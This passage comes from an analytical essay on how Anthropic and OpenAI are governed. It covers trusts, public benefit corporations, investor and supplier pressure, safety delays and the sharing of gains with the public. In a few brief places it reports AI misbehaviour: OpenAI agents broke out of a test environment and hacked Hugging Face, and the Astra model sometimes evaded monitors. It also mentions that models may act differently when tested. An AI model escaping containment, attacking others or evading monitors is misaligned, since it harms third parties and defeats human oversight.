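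The other half of "double trouble", harm to investors, is harder to find at OpenAI. Its investors nearly lost everything, but those who kept their stakes did extremely well, since the company was worth $852 billion by March 2026. Fried and Reiter get around this by also counting investors whom guardians "endangered", which is a much easier test to meet than harm.

### What the 2026 trial added

Fried and Reiter dated their paper May 3, 2026, just before several of the people involved testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. They had relied on press reports that Altman's haste to release products worried the directors. According to Stokel-Walker, an independent review had found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, led to Altman's dismissal.

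Most of the testimony fits the review. Newsday reports that Toner described "a pattern of behavior" with "no one single cause" and said a starting point was Sutskever confiding his own concerns. Sutskever had been thinking about them for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. In Khaleej Times' *former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust among top executives* (2026), Murati says Altman told one person one thing and another the opposite.

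Altman testified that there had been misunderstandings and that he "was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The jury did not have to decide whom to believe, because it found that Musk had sued too late.

Safety was still part of the problem. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that McCauley had "real doubts" about whether the directors could trust what Altman told them. She also said she increasingly doubted that the nonprofit was really overseeing the business, just as the stakes for safety were about to rise. Part-time directors depend on executives to tell them what a model can do, so they can't protect the mission if they can't believe the chief executive.

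The testimony makes the dismissal look more like a board losing confidence in an executive, which can happen at any company, than a sacrifice of profit for safety. Fried and Reiter argue that the guardians' motives don't change the outcome, and doubt that directors accountable to people with money at risk would have caused either crisis.

They may be right about OpenAI. Directors chosen by investors would probably have consulted Microsoft first, and might then have kept Altman. Keeping him would have avoided the crisis, but also left in charge a chief executive who the directors believed was misleading them.

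Accounts also differ on how hard Microsoft pushed for Altman's return. Fried and Reiter describe "considerable pressure" in private to bring him back. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, denied demanding his return. He testified that Microsoft had asked the board for clarity while planning to hire Altman and other staff if necessary, according to ABC7 News.

### Why Hershey, Novo Nordisk and Patagonia are different

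Trusts and foundations control several successful companies without fights like these. Fried and Reiter conclude that this should not reassure investors in OpenAI.

| Company | Who controls it | What the controller is for | Outside investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hershey | A charitable trust with about 80% of the votes | Paying for a school and its students | Yes |
| Novo Nordisk | A foundation that appoints most of the directors | Giving the company a stable basis and funding medical research and good causes | Yes |
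| Patagonia | A trust that holds all the voting shares | Protecting the company's environmental mission | No |

The Hershey trustees need the chocolate company's profits to pay for the school, so they want much the same thing as its other shareholders. Hershey is also an ordinary Delaware corporation, whose directors must put shareholders first. The Novo Nordisk Foundation also needs money from its company, the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk, to fund research. In late 2025 the foundation forced out most of the company's independent directors because it wanted a more thorough overhaul of the board than they did. The company had been losing ground to a rival in weight-loss drugs, and both sides wanted to restore its commercial success.

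In 2022 the family that owned Patagonia gave the voting shares to a trust and the rest to an environmental nonprofit, so there are no investors for the trust to defy. If the trust accepts lower profits, most of the loss falls on the nonprofit, which shares its goals.

OpenAI's Foundation also benefits from profit, because it owns a large part of the company and gives money away. But its mission could require it to block a profitable model, whereas the Hershey trustees would rarely help their school by turning down a profitable product.

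The contrast is convincing, though Hershey has had conflict too. In 2002 its trustees considered selling the company, and Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court to stop them in order to protect the local community. The law professors Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff, whose study Fried and Reiter cite, estimated that blocking the sale cost shareholders about $2.7 billion. This is arguably better evidence of harm to investors than Unilever's share price, and the harm came from a public official rather than self-appointed guardians. OpenAI's investors face a similar risk because two attorneys general supervise its Foundation.

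### How much can two failures prove?

As far as Fried and Reiter can tell, only Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI have had fully insulated guardians, and both companies had a crisis. Two cases are too few to estimate how often such arrangements fail. Even if only a third of companies with such guardians ever had a crisis, the chance that the first two both did would be 1 in 9. Fried and Reiter don't claim that guardians always fail, and they point out that the arrangement at Ben & Jerry's lasted two decades without open conflict.

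Neither company's guardians were probably fully insulated from investors, either. Unilever couldn't vote out the Ben & Jerry's directors, but it could transfer the Israeli business without their consent, and Magnum later changed the rules for serving on the board. OpenAI's investors had no vote on the nonprofit's directors, but Microsoft could offer jobs to the people who made the company valuable.

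Both groups therefore had less power in practice than they seemed to have on paper. Fried and Reiter suggest that the Ben & Jerry's directors may have misunderstood the limits of their power, and the same could be true of OpenAI's directors. Fried and Reiter conclude that giving guardians so much power is dangerous, but someone who cared mainly about the mission could conclude that the guardians needed more. The guardians might have succeeded if the Ben & Jerry's directors had been able to veto the transfer, or if OpenAI's directors had won over the staff first.

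Giving the guardians more power would not have improved their judgment. At Ben & Jerry's, the company's articles called for a "nonpartisan" social mission, and Fried and Reiter argue that the board went beyond it by taking sides on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. They also note that nobody in 2000 would have expected the board to start this fight. Guardians who choose their own successors may depart far from what the founders and investors originally agreed to.

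### The case for an override

Fried and Reiter propose letting a supermajority of investors remove the guardians, a power Anthropic gave its investors when it created its Trust. They hope the threat of removal will be enough. Fried told Gioino that he expects guardians to "back off" if investors strongly dislike their plans, so they can influence the company but "can't go too far". Fried and Reiter accept that this makes guardians less able to protect the public.

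An override might not have improved either case. With one, Unilever, the only shareholder of Ben & Jerry's, could have dismissed the directors whenever it liked, so they would have offered little protection from the start. At OpenAI, an override might have discouraged the directors from dismissing Altman. That would have made investors safer, but it would also have protected a chief executive whom the directors distrusted.

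The override makes more sense at a company with many shareholders, because a supermajority is hard to assemble over an ordinary disagreement. The override may also make investors more willing to provide the money an AI developer needs.

Fried and Reiter had expected new share sales, including a stock market listing, to dilute the founders' votes and make it harder for them to block an override. Anthropic's listing instead gave the founders most of the general vote, which removed much of this benefit.

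The threat of removal may still restrain the trustees, but it now comes mainly from the people running the company. Investors can benefit from that threat only when the founders agree with them.

In OpenAI's crisis, the chief executive and about 91% of the staff opposed the board. They had no vote, so they had to threaten to leave. At Anthropic, a similar alliance of founders and employees could apparently overrule the Trust by voting. If employees had equal votes and were as united as OpenAI's staff, they would meet even a 90% threshold.

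### Can guardians do their job if others can remove them?

The public most needs guardians when powerful people inside a company want to do something dangerous. Critics can argue that if those people can remove the guardians, the guardians keep their power only until they try to use it to stop such people. If the threat of removal alone made trustees back down, outsiders might never learn of it.

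The OpenAI crisis is a reason to question Fried and Reiter's view that investors would spare the guardians if humanity were really in danger. Most of the staff took Altman's side within three days, before the directors had explained their evidence in any detail. Altman and Brockman were calling employees to say there had been an "evil coup", according to testimony reported in The Mendocino Voice. In a real emergency, people might again have to choose whom to trust before they knew the facts.

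Removable guardians can still be useful. If removing them takes months and a large majority, they may be able to delay a release long enough for more tests or for a government to step in. Even a failed attempt to stop a release could alert the public to the danger.

A company could let a court, rather than investors or managers, remove guardians for dishonesty or neglect, but not simply because their decisions were expensive. OpenAI's present arrangement is closer to this, since attorneys general can take the Foundation's directors to court but investors cannot vote them out. Investors would still bear the risk that honest guardians make a very costly mistake.

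## Do the structures hold against pressure from investors, staff and rivals?

Anthropic and OpenAI both gave up money or time in 2026 to make their AI safer. According to the public record, executives made nearly all of these decisions, and the record shows no case of Anthropic's Trust forcing one on them. This fits the most common criticism of mission guardians, that they will do too little. Investors, suppliers, staff and rivals can all push a company toward profit without casting a shareholder vote.

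Fried and Reiter call this the "standard critique" and cite several versions of it. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), an unsigned note in the Harvard Law Review, concludes that a drift toward profit may be "inevitable". Law professors Ronit Levine-Schnur and Moran Ofir argue that directors appointed to serve the public have "largely symbolic" influence, because they usually have neither the support of shareholders nor money to bargain with.

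### Investors and the next funding round

AI developers keep needing more money, and investors decide whether to provide it. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, argued in 2023 that for this reason "even creative governance structures will struggle to tame the profit motive". Gad Weiss, another legal scholar, notes that venture capital investors provide money in stages. Investors can therefore put pressure on a startup that puts safety ahead of growth without removing a director, because it may get less money or worse terms at the next stage.

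In a memo to staff that leaked in July 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged that investors who might join later funding rounds could gain "some soft power" over the company.

*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since taken on about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing. That is about 13 years of revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026, when Anthropic took in $17 billion. According to Zinner, about $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 30. If the payments are evenly spread, Anthropic will still owe about $17 billion during any 90-day delay in releasing a model.

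Anthropic could afford such a delay. Mowshowitz counted $131 billion on hand before the listing, which brought in about $117 billion more. The total would cover the year's commitments about three and a half times, so no single investor can leave the company short of money soon. The pressure comes from the other $825 billion in commitments, which Anthropic can pay only if its revenue keeps growing or investors keep buying its shares.

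Anthropic also has a reason to commit early to buying computing. It spent $5 billion in the third quarter on computing under short-term contracts, which cost far more than multi-year ones. A company would pay more if it waited to order computers for its next models until it knew the models were safe.

### Suppliers who are also shareholders

Amazon and Google together own about 28% of Anthropic, but their shares carry no vote on ordinary matters. A contract also caps Google's stake at 15%, according to Fortune (2026). The two companies influence Anthropic through what they sell and lend to it.

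In April 2026 Google committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic, of which $30 billion depended on milestones. Zinner reports that Google's $10 billion share purchase at the listing cut the financing Anthropic could still request from $20 billion to $10 billion. Six other suppliers and technology companies bought shares in the same private sale. Anthropic's supplier contracts determine when it can draw on financing, which deliveries trigger payments, and what happens if it fails to pay rent. Zinner cautions that having these contractual rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

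Weiss expects technology companies to use such leverage for their own interests at the expense of safety. Google's interests in a dispute over a release are hard to predict. Its stake in Anthropic is worth about $200 billion at the listing valuation, and Anthropic has committed to spend about $121 billion on Google's cloud services. Both give Google a reason to want Anthropic to grow quickly. But Google sells competing models, so it might also gain if Anthropic held a model back.

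Another competitor, Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now owns xAI's business, rents computers to Anthropic. It charges $1.25 billion a month ($15 billion a year) under an agreement that runs to May 2029 and that either side can cancel, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors. SpaceX could therefore withdraw this computing power without owning any Anthropic shares.

### Staff with shares, and founders who are hard to replace

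*Amoral Drift* calls employees paid in shares "superstakeholders" and predicts that they will care more about profit than about the mission. They have more influence than most investors because a developer can't build models without them, as OpenAI's directors learned when nearly all the staff threatened to leave in 2023.

A single delay may not upset staff much. In the earlier example, a risky release raises the company's expected value by 0.4%, so an employee with $5 million of shares would forgo an expected gain of $20,000 if the board delayed it. If repeated delays let a rival take the lead and the share price fell by 30%, the same employee would lose $1.5 million. Staff are therefore more likely to resist a board that they think is letting rivals get ahead than one that holds back a single model.

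Employees also push companies to be more careful. AP's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) attributes a delay that September to concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic the same month and accused AI developers of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for flaws in its safety methods, stayed, but put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. A company that wants to keep such people has a reason to be careful even if nobody can enforce its duty to the public.

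Weiss adds that a valuable founder can prevent a company from focusing on safety. Sam Altman had this power at OpenAI in 2023, although he owned no shares. Anthropic's founders have similar power in addition to their votes. The Trust's directors might hesitate to dismiss Amodei if they thought the other founders would leave with him.

### Rivals without guardians

Fried and Reiter argue that rivals will take whatever opportunities a careful company gives up. This also applies to speed because, as Rosenbacke and colleagues note, each company can slow its own work but not its rivals'.

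Competition can lead directors to release a dangerous model even if they give the public's losses the same weight as shareholders'. In the earlier example, holding the model back costs shareholders an expected $4 billion and saves outsiders an expected $10 billion. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a rival will soon release an equally dangerous model, and that criminals could do the same harm with either one. Holding back then saves outsiders only a fifth as much, or $2 billion, which is less than it costs shareholders, so these directors would approve the release.

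This reasoning works only if the rival's model would cause the same catastrophe. If the danger is that a model might escape its developer's control, a second model adds a second chance of disaster. In that case, holding back would save outsiders about $10 billion, whatever the rival did. Directors who hear that someone else will release a dangerous model anyway should therefore ask what makes it dangerous.

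### Where Anthropic gave up money

Anthropic's most expensive refusal probably came in early 2026, when the US Defense Department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. Amodei said publicly in February that the company would not give way. He argued that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values and that current models were not reliable enough to control such weapons.

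The contract was worth up to $200 million, little more than 1% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, but the government's retaliation threatened to cost the company far more. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk, which could force military contractors to stop using Claude in their defense work. Anthropic sued in March and told the court that it could lose billions of dollars in revenue that year. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but an appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend a related designation. Anthropic's refusal also brought some commercial benefit, as Claude topped Apple's US chart of free apps within days.

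In April Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to about 50 organizations. It wanted them to repair their systems before attackers had similar tools, and promised them up to $100 million of free use. According to the safety report Anthropic published with the model, the company's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this restriction.

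Anthropic released a safer version to the public in June. Dianne Penn, a product executive, said at the time that the company was being "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic gave up about two months of wider sales as a result, though the loss may have been smaller because the company was short of computing power and might have struggled to serve everyone who wanted the model.

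### Where critics see retreat

In the same month as its dispute with the Defense Department, Anthropic narrowed its promise to pause work on dangerous models. It justified the change by pointing to rivals. According to the policy text quoted by Axios, if one developer paused while less careful ones moved ahead, the result could be "a world that is less safe". The change cost Anthropic nothing and may save it from an expensive pause.

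The board had to consult the Trust before making the change, but nothing public shows whether the trustees objected.

The policy still contains rules that could affect the business. According to Rijo, Anthropic warned investors in November that it "may imminently meet" the policy's definition of AI dramatically accelerating progress, which would trigger further safety requirements.

Critics object to Anthropic taking money from governments in the Persian Gulf. In a leaked 2025 memo, chief executive Dario Amodei admitted that such investments would probably enrich dictators and that people would accuse the company of hypocrisy. But he estimated that the region had at least $100 billion to invest and thought Anthropic needed access to it to stay at the frontier. He planned to accept the money without giving the investors power over the company. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested in September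 2025, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, followed in February 2026. The memo is the best evidence that the need for capital changes decisions, because Amodei gave that need as his reason.

The third complaint concerns SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. As first written, it would have let the state's attorney general sue a developer for inadequate precautions before any harm occurred. In July 2024 Anthropic asked legislators to remove most of this power and to drop a proposed state agency. It argued that detailed rules would soon become outdated, and that companies should choose their own precautions and be held responsible for them if a catastrophe occurred. After legislators made many of the changes, Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

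Anthropic's position was reasonable for harms that a company can pay for. It was weaker for the largest catastrophes, because a bankrupt developer can't compensate the victims. Critics were especially disappointed that Anthropic had asked for a weaker law, because it had given the slow pace of lawmaking as a reason for its own safeguards.

### The call to slow down

Anthropic has also asked for limits on the whole industry. In June 2026, it called for a global pause in AI development, Axios reports. In September, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Amodei wrote that the industry must slow down improvements to its most capable models. He promised outside evaluators permanent access similar to that of employees. Altman promised the same, Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with the general direction.

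Anthropic has not promised to slow down on its own. In Mowshowitz's reading of its October filing, the company will admit the evaluators but will take the other steps only if the whole industry does. Amodei also thinks democratic countries can slow down only to a limited extent because they feel a need to stay ahead of China.

This position is consistent with Anthropic's explanation for narrowing its pause commitment, and a joint slowdown would remove the pressure from rivals. But it also means the call has required little of the company so far. Rosenbacke and colleagues doubt that investors who have paid for so much computing power will let companies slow down. Anthropic told the same investors that it expects to use AI to build better AI, so it would have to persuade them to accept slower progress on that plan.

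### Has OpenAI's safety committee stopped anything?

OpenAI announced in September 2024 that its Safety and Security Committee, together with the full board, could delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. In an interview republished by Fortune (2025), the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press that its remit covered "the entire swath of safety and security issues", including chatbots that damage people's mental health. Tech Now's *Who Is Zico Kolter* reports that he declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release.

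Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested a delay, which is the best public evidence that it uses its power. These requests are weaker than an order to halt a release, which the memorandum with California allows the committee to give. OpenAI has not publicly said that the committee has given such an order.

OpenAI did slow down that summer, after its AI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models. The company kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until August 28. On August 7, it also found that a new model, Astra, might be dangerously good at cyberattacks, and it delayed parts of the model's development and release.

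*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its AI development over safety. The company described the cost as "great" but gave no total. It estimated that its new monitoring would use about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. Experts told Fortune that the computing needed to investigate the hack had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That is tiny for a company worth $852 billion, and the delays to research may have mattered more.

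In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI committed to strong safeguards during development for any model that reaches the "Critical" level of risk. An internal group recommends the safeguards, which the company's leaders can accept or reject. The committee oversees these decisions, but Stokel-Walker reports that the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

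Government pressure may have contributed too. The Trump administration was working on a process for testing models before release, and a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay. Around the same time, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

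On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level but judged the company's safeguards sufficient. OpenAI released the model two days later. Its *Safety overview* (2026) says Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what its written reasoning revealed, and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI also found Astra less likely to break safety rules overall. A committee focused only on the mission could have accepted that tradeoff, but OpenAI did not mention the committee in any of these three announcements.

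Later that month OpenAI held back an updated model, GPT-6.1 Astra, saying it "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). The researchers who raised concerns clearly influenced the decision, but it is less clear whether the committee did.

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that an untested power to stop a model is "a claim, not a fact". They want companies to publish how many decisions changed after a challenge, which they consider more informative than the number of releases stopped. OpenAI could publish its number of changed decisions without revealing how its models work.

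### Structure or conviction?

A company's structure makes a difference if the same leaders would have acted differently without it. The table lists who made or announced each decision and what the public record shows about the role of guardians or the balancing duty.

| Decision | Who made or announced it | Known role of guardians or the balancing duty |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic refuses the Defense Department's terms | Amodei | None |
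| Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview | Anthropic's management | None |
| Anthropic narrows its promise to pause | Anthropic's board | Trust had to be consulted |
| Anthropic seeks Gulf investment | Amodei | None |
| Anthropic asks for changes to SB 1047 | Anthropic's management | None |
| Anthropic calls for an industry slowdown | Amodei | None |
| OpenAI pauses training and delays Astra | OpenAI's management | None announced |
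| OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI, after researchers raised concerns | Unclear |
| Someone at OpenAI requests two delays | Safety and Security Committee | The committee made the requests |

Amodei's convictions explain Anthropic's refusal of the Defense Department's terms better than the company's legal form does. An ordinary company's board can also turn down a customer, and the business judgment rule would normally protect that decision. OpenAI was also a PBC, yet it reached an agreement with the department within hours of the government's move against Anthropic. OpenAI said its contract protected against the same two uses that concerned Anthropic, so the companies may have disagreed about what protection was enough. Either way, a PBC board's balancing duty did not lead them to the same decision.

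Developers' positions on SB 1047 didn't follow simply from their legal form either. OpenAI, then controlled by a nonprofit, opposed the bill. Anthropic, a PBC, gave the amended version cautious support. Musk endorsed it three months after xAI gave up its benefit corporation status.

The public record probably understates guardians' influence. Boards settle most disagreements in private, as the directors of Ben & Jerry's did for two decades, and executives may drop a plan because they expect the guardians to object. The structure may also help indirectly by attracting founders and staff who care about safety. But Anthropic had the same Trust when it refused the Defense Department and when it narrowed its promise to pause, so the Trust's existence alone can't explain both decisions.

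The two delays that Kolter described are stronger evidence that structure matters, because people outside management requested them. But most of the people who could enforce the committee's wishes also sit on the company's board, and the law professor Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

At Anthropic's listing, Amodei said that an "obsession with safety and public benefit" was in the company's DNA, NPR reports. If he is right, its culture may for now protect the public more than its charter does. But a culture can change with a company's leaders. Ortutay recalls that Google put its motto, "Don't Be Evil", in its 2004 prospectus. The motto was not legally binding, and critics have accused Google of abandoning it.

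### Do public benefit corporations behave differently?

A large study comparing how PBCs and similar ordinary companies treat the public would be better evidence than a few decisions by two AI developers, but most of the best-known research measures something else. In *The Future or Fancy?* (2021), the law professors Michael Dorff, James Hicks and Steven Davidoff Solomon studied venture capital funding and found that conventional investors were willing to back PBCs. Those investors may value the mission or expect it to cost them little.

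*The "Value" of a Public Benefit Corporation* (Fisch and Solomon, 2021) examines the purposes stated in the charters of leading PBCs and finds most of these purposes too vague to have much legal force or to reliably constrain the companies' behavior. A company with a vague charter may still behave well.

Simply comparing the conduct of PBCs with that of other companies would also be misleading, because founders who already care about the public are more likely to choose the form. If PBCs polluted less or tested their products more carefully, the founders' values could explain the whole difference. Researchers could partly avoid this problem by comparing companies that converted after going public, as Veeva did, with similar companies before and after the change. They would still have to account for whatever made each company convert.

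Some AI developers that are ordinary companies have also made safety commitments. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct under which its models must never resist correction or shutdown, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. Because there are so few developers and their founders are so different, nobody can yet tell how much of their conduct comes from being a PBC.

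## Can these structures rebalance private gains and public losses?

In the release example, releasing the model gives shareholders an expected gain of about $4 billion and everyone else an expected loss of $10 billion. A company could correct this imbalance by holding the model back, or by releasing it and sharing the proceeds with the public. The balancing duty, Anthropic's Trust and the OpenAI Foundation's votes can help prevent a bad release. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, its founders' pledges and the Foundation's stake in OpenAI are ways to share the proceeds. Only holding the model back can spare the public the whole loss, because the shareholders' expected gain is too small to make up for it.

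### What prevention is worth

The balancing duty lets a board refuse the release and record its real reason, which spares outsiders the full $10 billion loss. The duty gives outsiders no protection if the board approves the release.

A trust or foundation makes refusal more likely if it picks directors who are willing to refuse. Suppose an ordinary board would turn down such a release 20% of the time, and a board chosen by trustees 50% of the time. On average, the trustees would save outsiders $3 billion and cost shareholders $1.2 billion. These percentages are invented, and the public record is too thin to replace them with real ones. But even a slight influence is valuable with this much at stake, since raising the chance of refusal by two percentage points would save outsiders an expected $200 million.

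None of these structures makes the company pay if its board decides wrongly. Shareholders keep their limited liability, and neither Anthropic's trustees nor the OpenAI Foundation has promised to compensate victims.

### What sharing is worth

The table shows what happens if the public owns part of the developer and the board releases the model anyway. For comparison, the last row shows what happens if the board refuses to release it.

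| Public's share of the company | Other shareholders' expected result | Outsiders' expected result | Society as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | gain of $4 billion | loss of $10 billion | loss of $6 billion |
| 5% | gain of $3.8 billion | loss of $9.8 billion | loss of $6 billion |
| 20% | gain of $3.2 billion | loss of $9.2 billion | loss of $6 billion |
| 100% | none | loss of $6 billion | loss of $6 billion |
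| Any share, but the board refuses | none | none | none |

Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund holds about 5% of the company. In the example, a 5% share of the expected gain is $0.2 billion, or 2% of the public's expected loss. A trust that raised the chance of refusal by two percentage points would benefit the public as much. Even if shareholders gave up their entire gain to the public, the public would still be $6 billion worse off.

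Giving the public a share of the company doesn't change the shareholders' incentives either. If they give away a fifth, their possible gain and possible loss both shrink by a fifth, so the release still looks profitable to them.

A stake in the developer would also lose its value just when victims need the money, which the averages don't show. In the example, a 5% stake is worth $50 billion until the catastrophe and nothing afterward. A fund could avoid this by selling its shares early and buying other assets, but $50 billion would cover only 0.5% of a $10 trillion loss.

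Sharing gains with the public works better when a release is good for society overall but leaves some people worse off. If the chance of catastrophe were 1 in 10,000, shareholders would expect to gain about $4.9 billion and outsiders to lose $1 billion. A 20% public share would be worth about $0.98 billion, almost enough to cover the public's expected loss. If a catastrophe happened, its victims would still get nothing from the shares.

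A fund that owns an AI developer's shares is also suited to addressing harms that grow with the developer's success. If the developer becomes rich because its models replace workers, the fund will have the most money when the most people need help. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) gives job losses as its main example of what the new fund might address. Selling the fund's shares at the offer price could in theory raise $70,000 for each of a million displaced workers, though selling so many at once would push the price down.

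### Who controls the shared money?

The fund's nonvoting shares were worth about $70 billion at the offer price of $83. 日本時事新聞's *米アンソロピック、株式5％を「公益基金」に拠出 株価が5割上がるごとに最大2％追加* (2026), a Japanese report on the final prospectus, reports that Anthropic's board may give the fund up to another 2% of the company's shares each time the share price passes a milestone. The first milestone is 50% above the offer price, or $124.50, and each later one is 50% above the last. To pass a milestone, the price must close above it on at least 90 of 120 consecutive trading days. If the price rose tenfold, it would pass five milestones, and the board could bring the total contribution to about 15%.

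The fund is a wholly owned subsidiary of Anthropic. Until it gives away its shares or the money from selling them, the public has no legal claim on either. For now, Anthropic's board decides what the fund distributes. Once the board approves separate rules for the fund, four managers will take over: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, their co-founder Jack Clark, and Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the Trust.

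| | Approximate size | Who decides how to use it | Purpose | Can they change their minds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | 5% of Anthropic, $70 billion | Anthropic's board, then the four managers | Donations, direct payments and other public benefit work, but no lobbying or political giving | They choose when and what to give; further contributions are optional |
| Anthropic founders' pledges | 8% of Anthropic, $110 billion | Each founder | Whatever causes the founder chooses | Yes |
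| OpenAI Foundation's stake | 22% of OpenAI, $190 billion | The Foundation's board | The Foundation's charitable mission | Not without breaking charity law |

The figure for the founders' pledges assumes each of the seven gives away 80% of about 240 million shares. Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) describes the pledge as 80% of their wealth. According to the prospectus, the pledges are voluntary, revocable and not legally binding. A founder could also fulfill the pledge by giving to a cause that does not offset public losses from AI, such as an opera house.

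Anthropic also matches shares that its employees pledge to donate, and about half of its employees take part. The match cost the company $2.1 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about 6% of its operating expenses, 日本時事新聞 reports. Anthropic estimates that these shares, together with the fund and the founders' pledges, bring the total for the public good to roughly 20% of its shares. Less than half of that total is in the fund or already matched, and the rest depends largely on people honoring their pledges.

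OpenAI's arrangement is more binding than Anthropic's, because two attorneys general can sue if the OpenAI Foundation uses its assets for anything but its mission. Anthropic set up its fund as a limited liability company rather than a charity so that the fund could switch between kinds of giving, and no attorney general supervises it as a charity. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it announced that the Foundation would begin with a $25 billion commitment to health research and to protecting society against AI's risks.

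The people harmed by AI do not choose how to spend the money in either case. The public has some control over taxes, which are a much older way of sharing a company's gains. The US federal government taxes corporate profits at 21%, companies cannot revoke the payment, and elected officials decide how to use it.

### When guardians also manage the money

Sharing the gains can make it harder to prevent losses if the same people are responsible for both. The Trust's members own no Anthropic shares, so personal holdings won't sway them. But Shah will help manage about $70 billion of shares on the public's behalf, and if the price passes the first milestone, the board could add more than $40 billion. He also runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, which works to make medicine available in poorer countries, so he knows how many people that money could help, and a trustee in his position has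 an unselfish reason to want a higher share price.

The OpenAI Foundation's directors have a similar conflict, but its effect should be small for a single release. In the example, a successful release raises the company's value by half a percent, which would rarely determine whether the price stays above a milestone for months. A long pause that let rivals overtake the company would matter far more.

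Anthropic presents the milestones as a public-spirited version of executive pay, in which technology companies give their leaders more shares as the company grows. The comparison is apt, but the milestones share the drawback of such pay, since they reward growth and none of them depends on safety. Anthropic could reduce the conflict by keeping trustees out of the fund's management, or by tying new contributions to something other than the share price.

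Ellen Aprill, a tax law professor, told Stokel-Walker that OpenAI's final settlement protects the public better than earlier proposals that would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants. The arithmetic supports her view, because a nonprofit that could only spend its share of the proceeds would recover less than a tenth of the public's loss, while one that used its power to block the release would prevent all of it.

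### Letting the public sue

The people who would lose $10 billion cannot sue over the balancing duty. Delaware's legislators could give them that right, or give it to a state official who would filter out weak claims, as attorneys general do for charities. Shareholders usually don't want the release stopped, but either change would bring in a plaintiff who does.

A new right to sue would achieve little under directors' present duty. Section 365 lets an informed board without a conflict of interest approve the release, so the public's representative would normally lose. The suit might still force a careless board to read the company's safety test results.

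Legislators would therefore have to make the duty stricter as well. They could, for example, forbid a release if the directors themselves expected it to do more harm than good. Directors might respond by not making an estimate, or by making a low one. Judges would then have to decide whether a risk was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, even though experts' estimates might differ by more than that.

Delaware also has a reason not to try, because it earns much of its revenue from incorporating companies, and they could reincorporate elsewhere. A federal law would be harder to avoid.

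### Publishing the rules

In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, Stein-Perlman complained that outsiders could not judge the Trust while its terms were secret. Anthropic largely fixed this by publishing the trust agreement before its listing.

Publishing the Trust's terms lets employees and investors find out what their votes can do and lets journalists notice if the terms change, though it gives nobody a new power. It might also help someone who wants to weaken the Trust. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that a public map of who holds which powers "also shows where to apply pressure". This is a weak reason for secrecy at Anthropic, because the founders are the people best placed to overrule the Trust and they have always known its terms.

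OpenAI has more left to publish, starting with the contract that defines its safety committee's power.

### An independent evaluator

Trustees and directors can act only on what they know. Gadinis points to a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that the company may lose visibility into its own processes as Claude writes most of its code. The outside evaluators that Amodei has promised to admit could help keep trustees and directors informed.

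In the release example, an outside evaluator would mostly affect the argument about probabilities. If an evaluator with full access reports that the chance of catastrophe is closer to 1 in 250 than 1 in 1,000, directors will find it harder to defend the release by disputing the risk, and trustees will have better grounds for replacing a director who ignores the report.

An evaluator's report still can't stop a developer from going ahead. Amodei has cited bank supervision as a model, but Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that his plan leaves out the mandatory fees and enforcement powers that make it work. Banks must pay their supervisors, who can escalate from questions to warnings to orders that freeze a product or block a dividend. An evaluator who depends on the developer for money and access may soften a report to keep both. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of the accounting firm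 Arthur Andersen, which earned millions from Enron and approved its accounts.

Even an honest and independent evaluator could be wrong, because models sometimes behave differently when they detect a test.

### Named people with the power to stop

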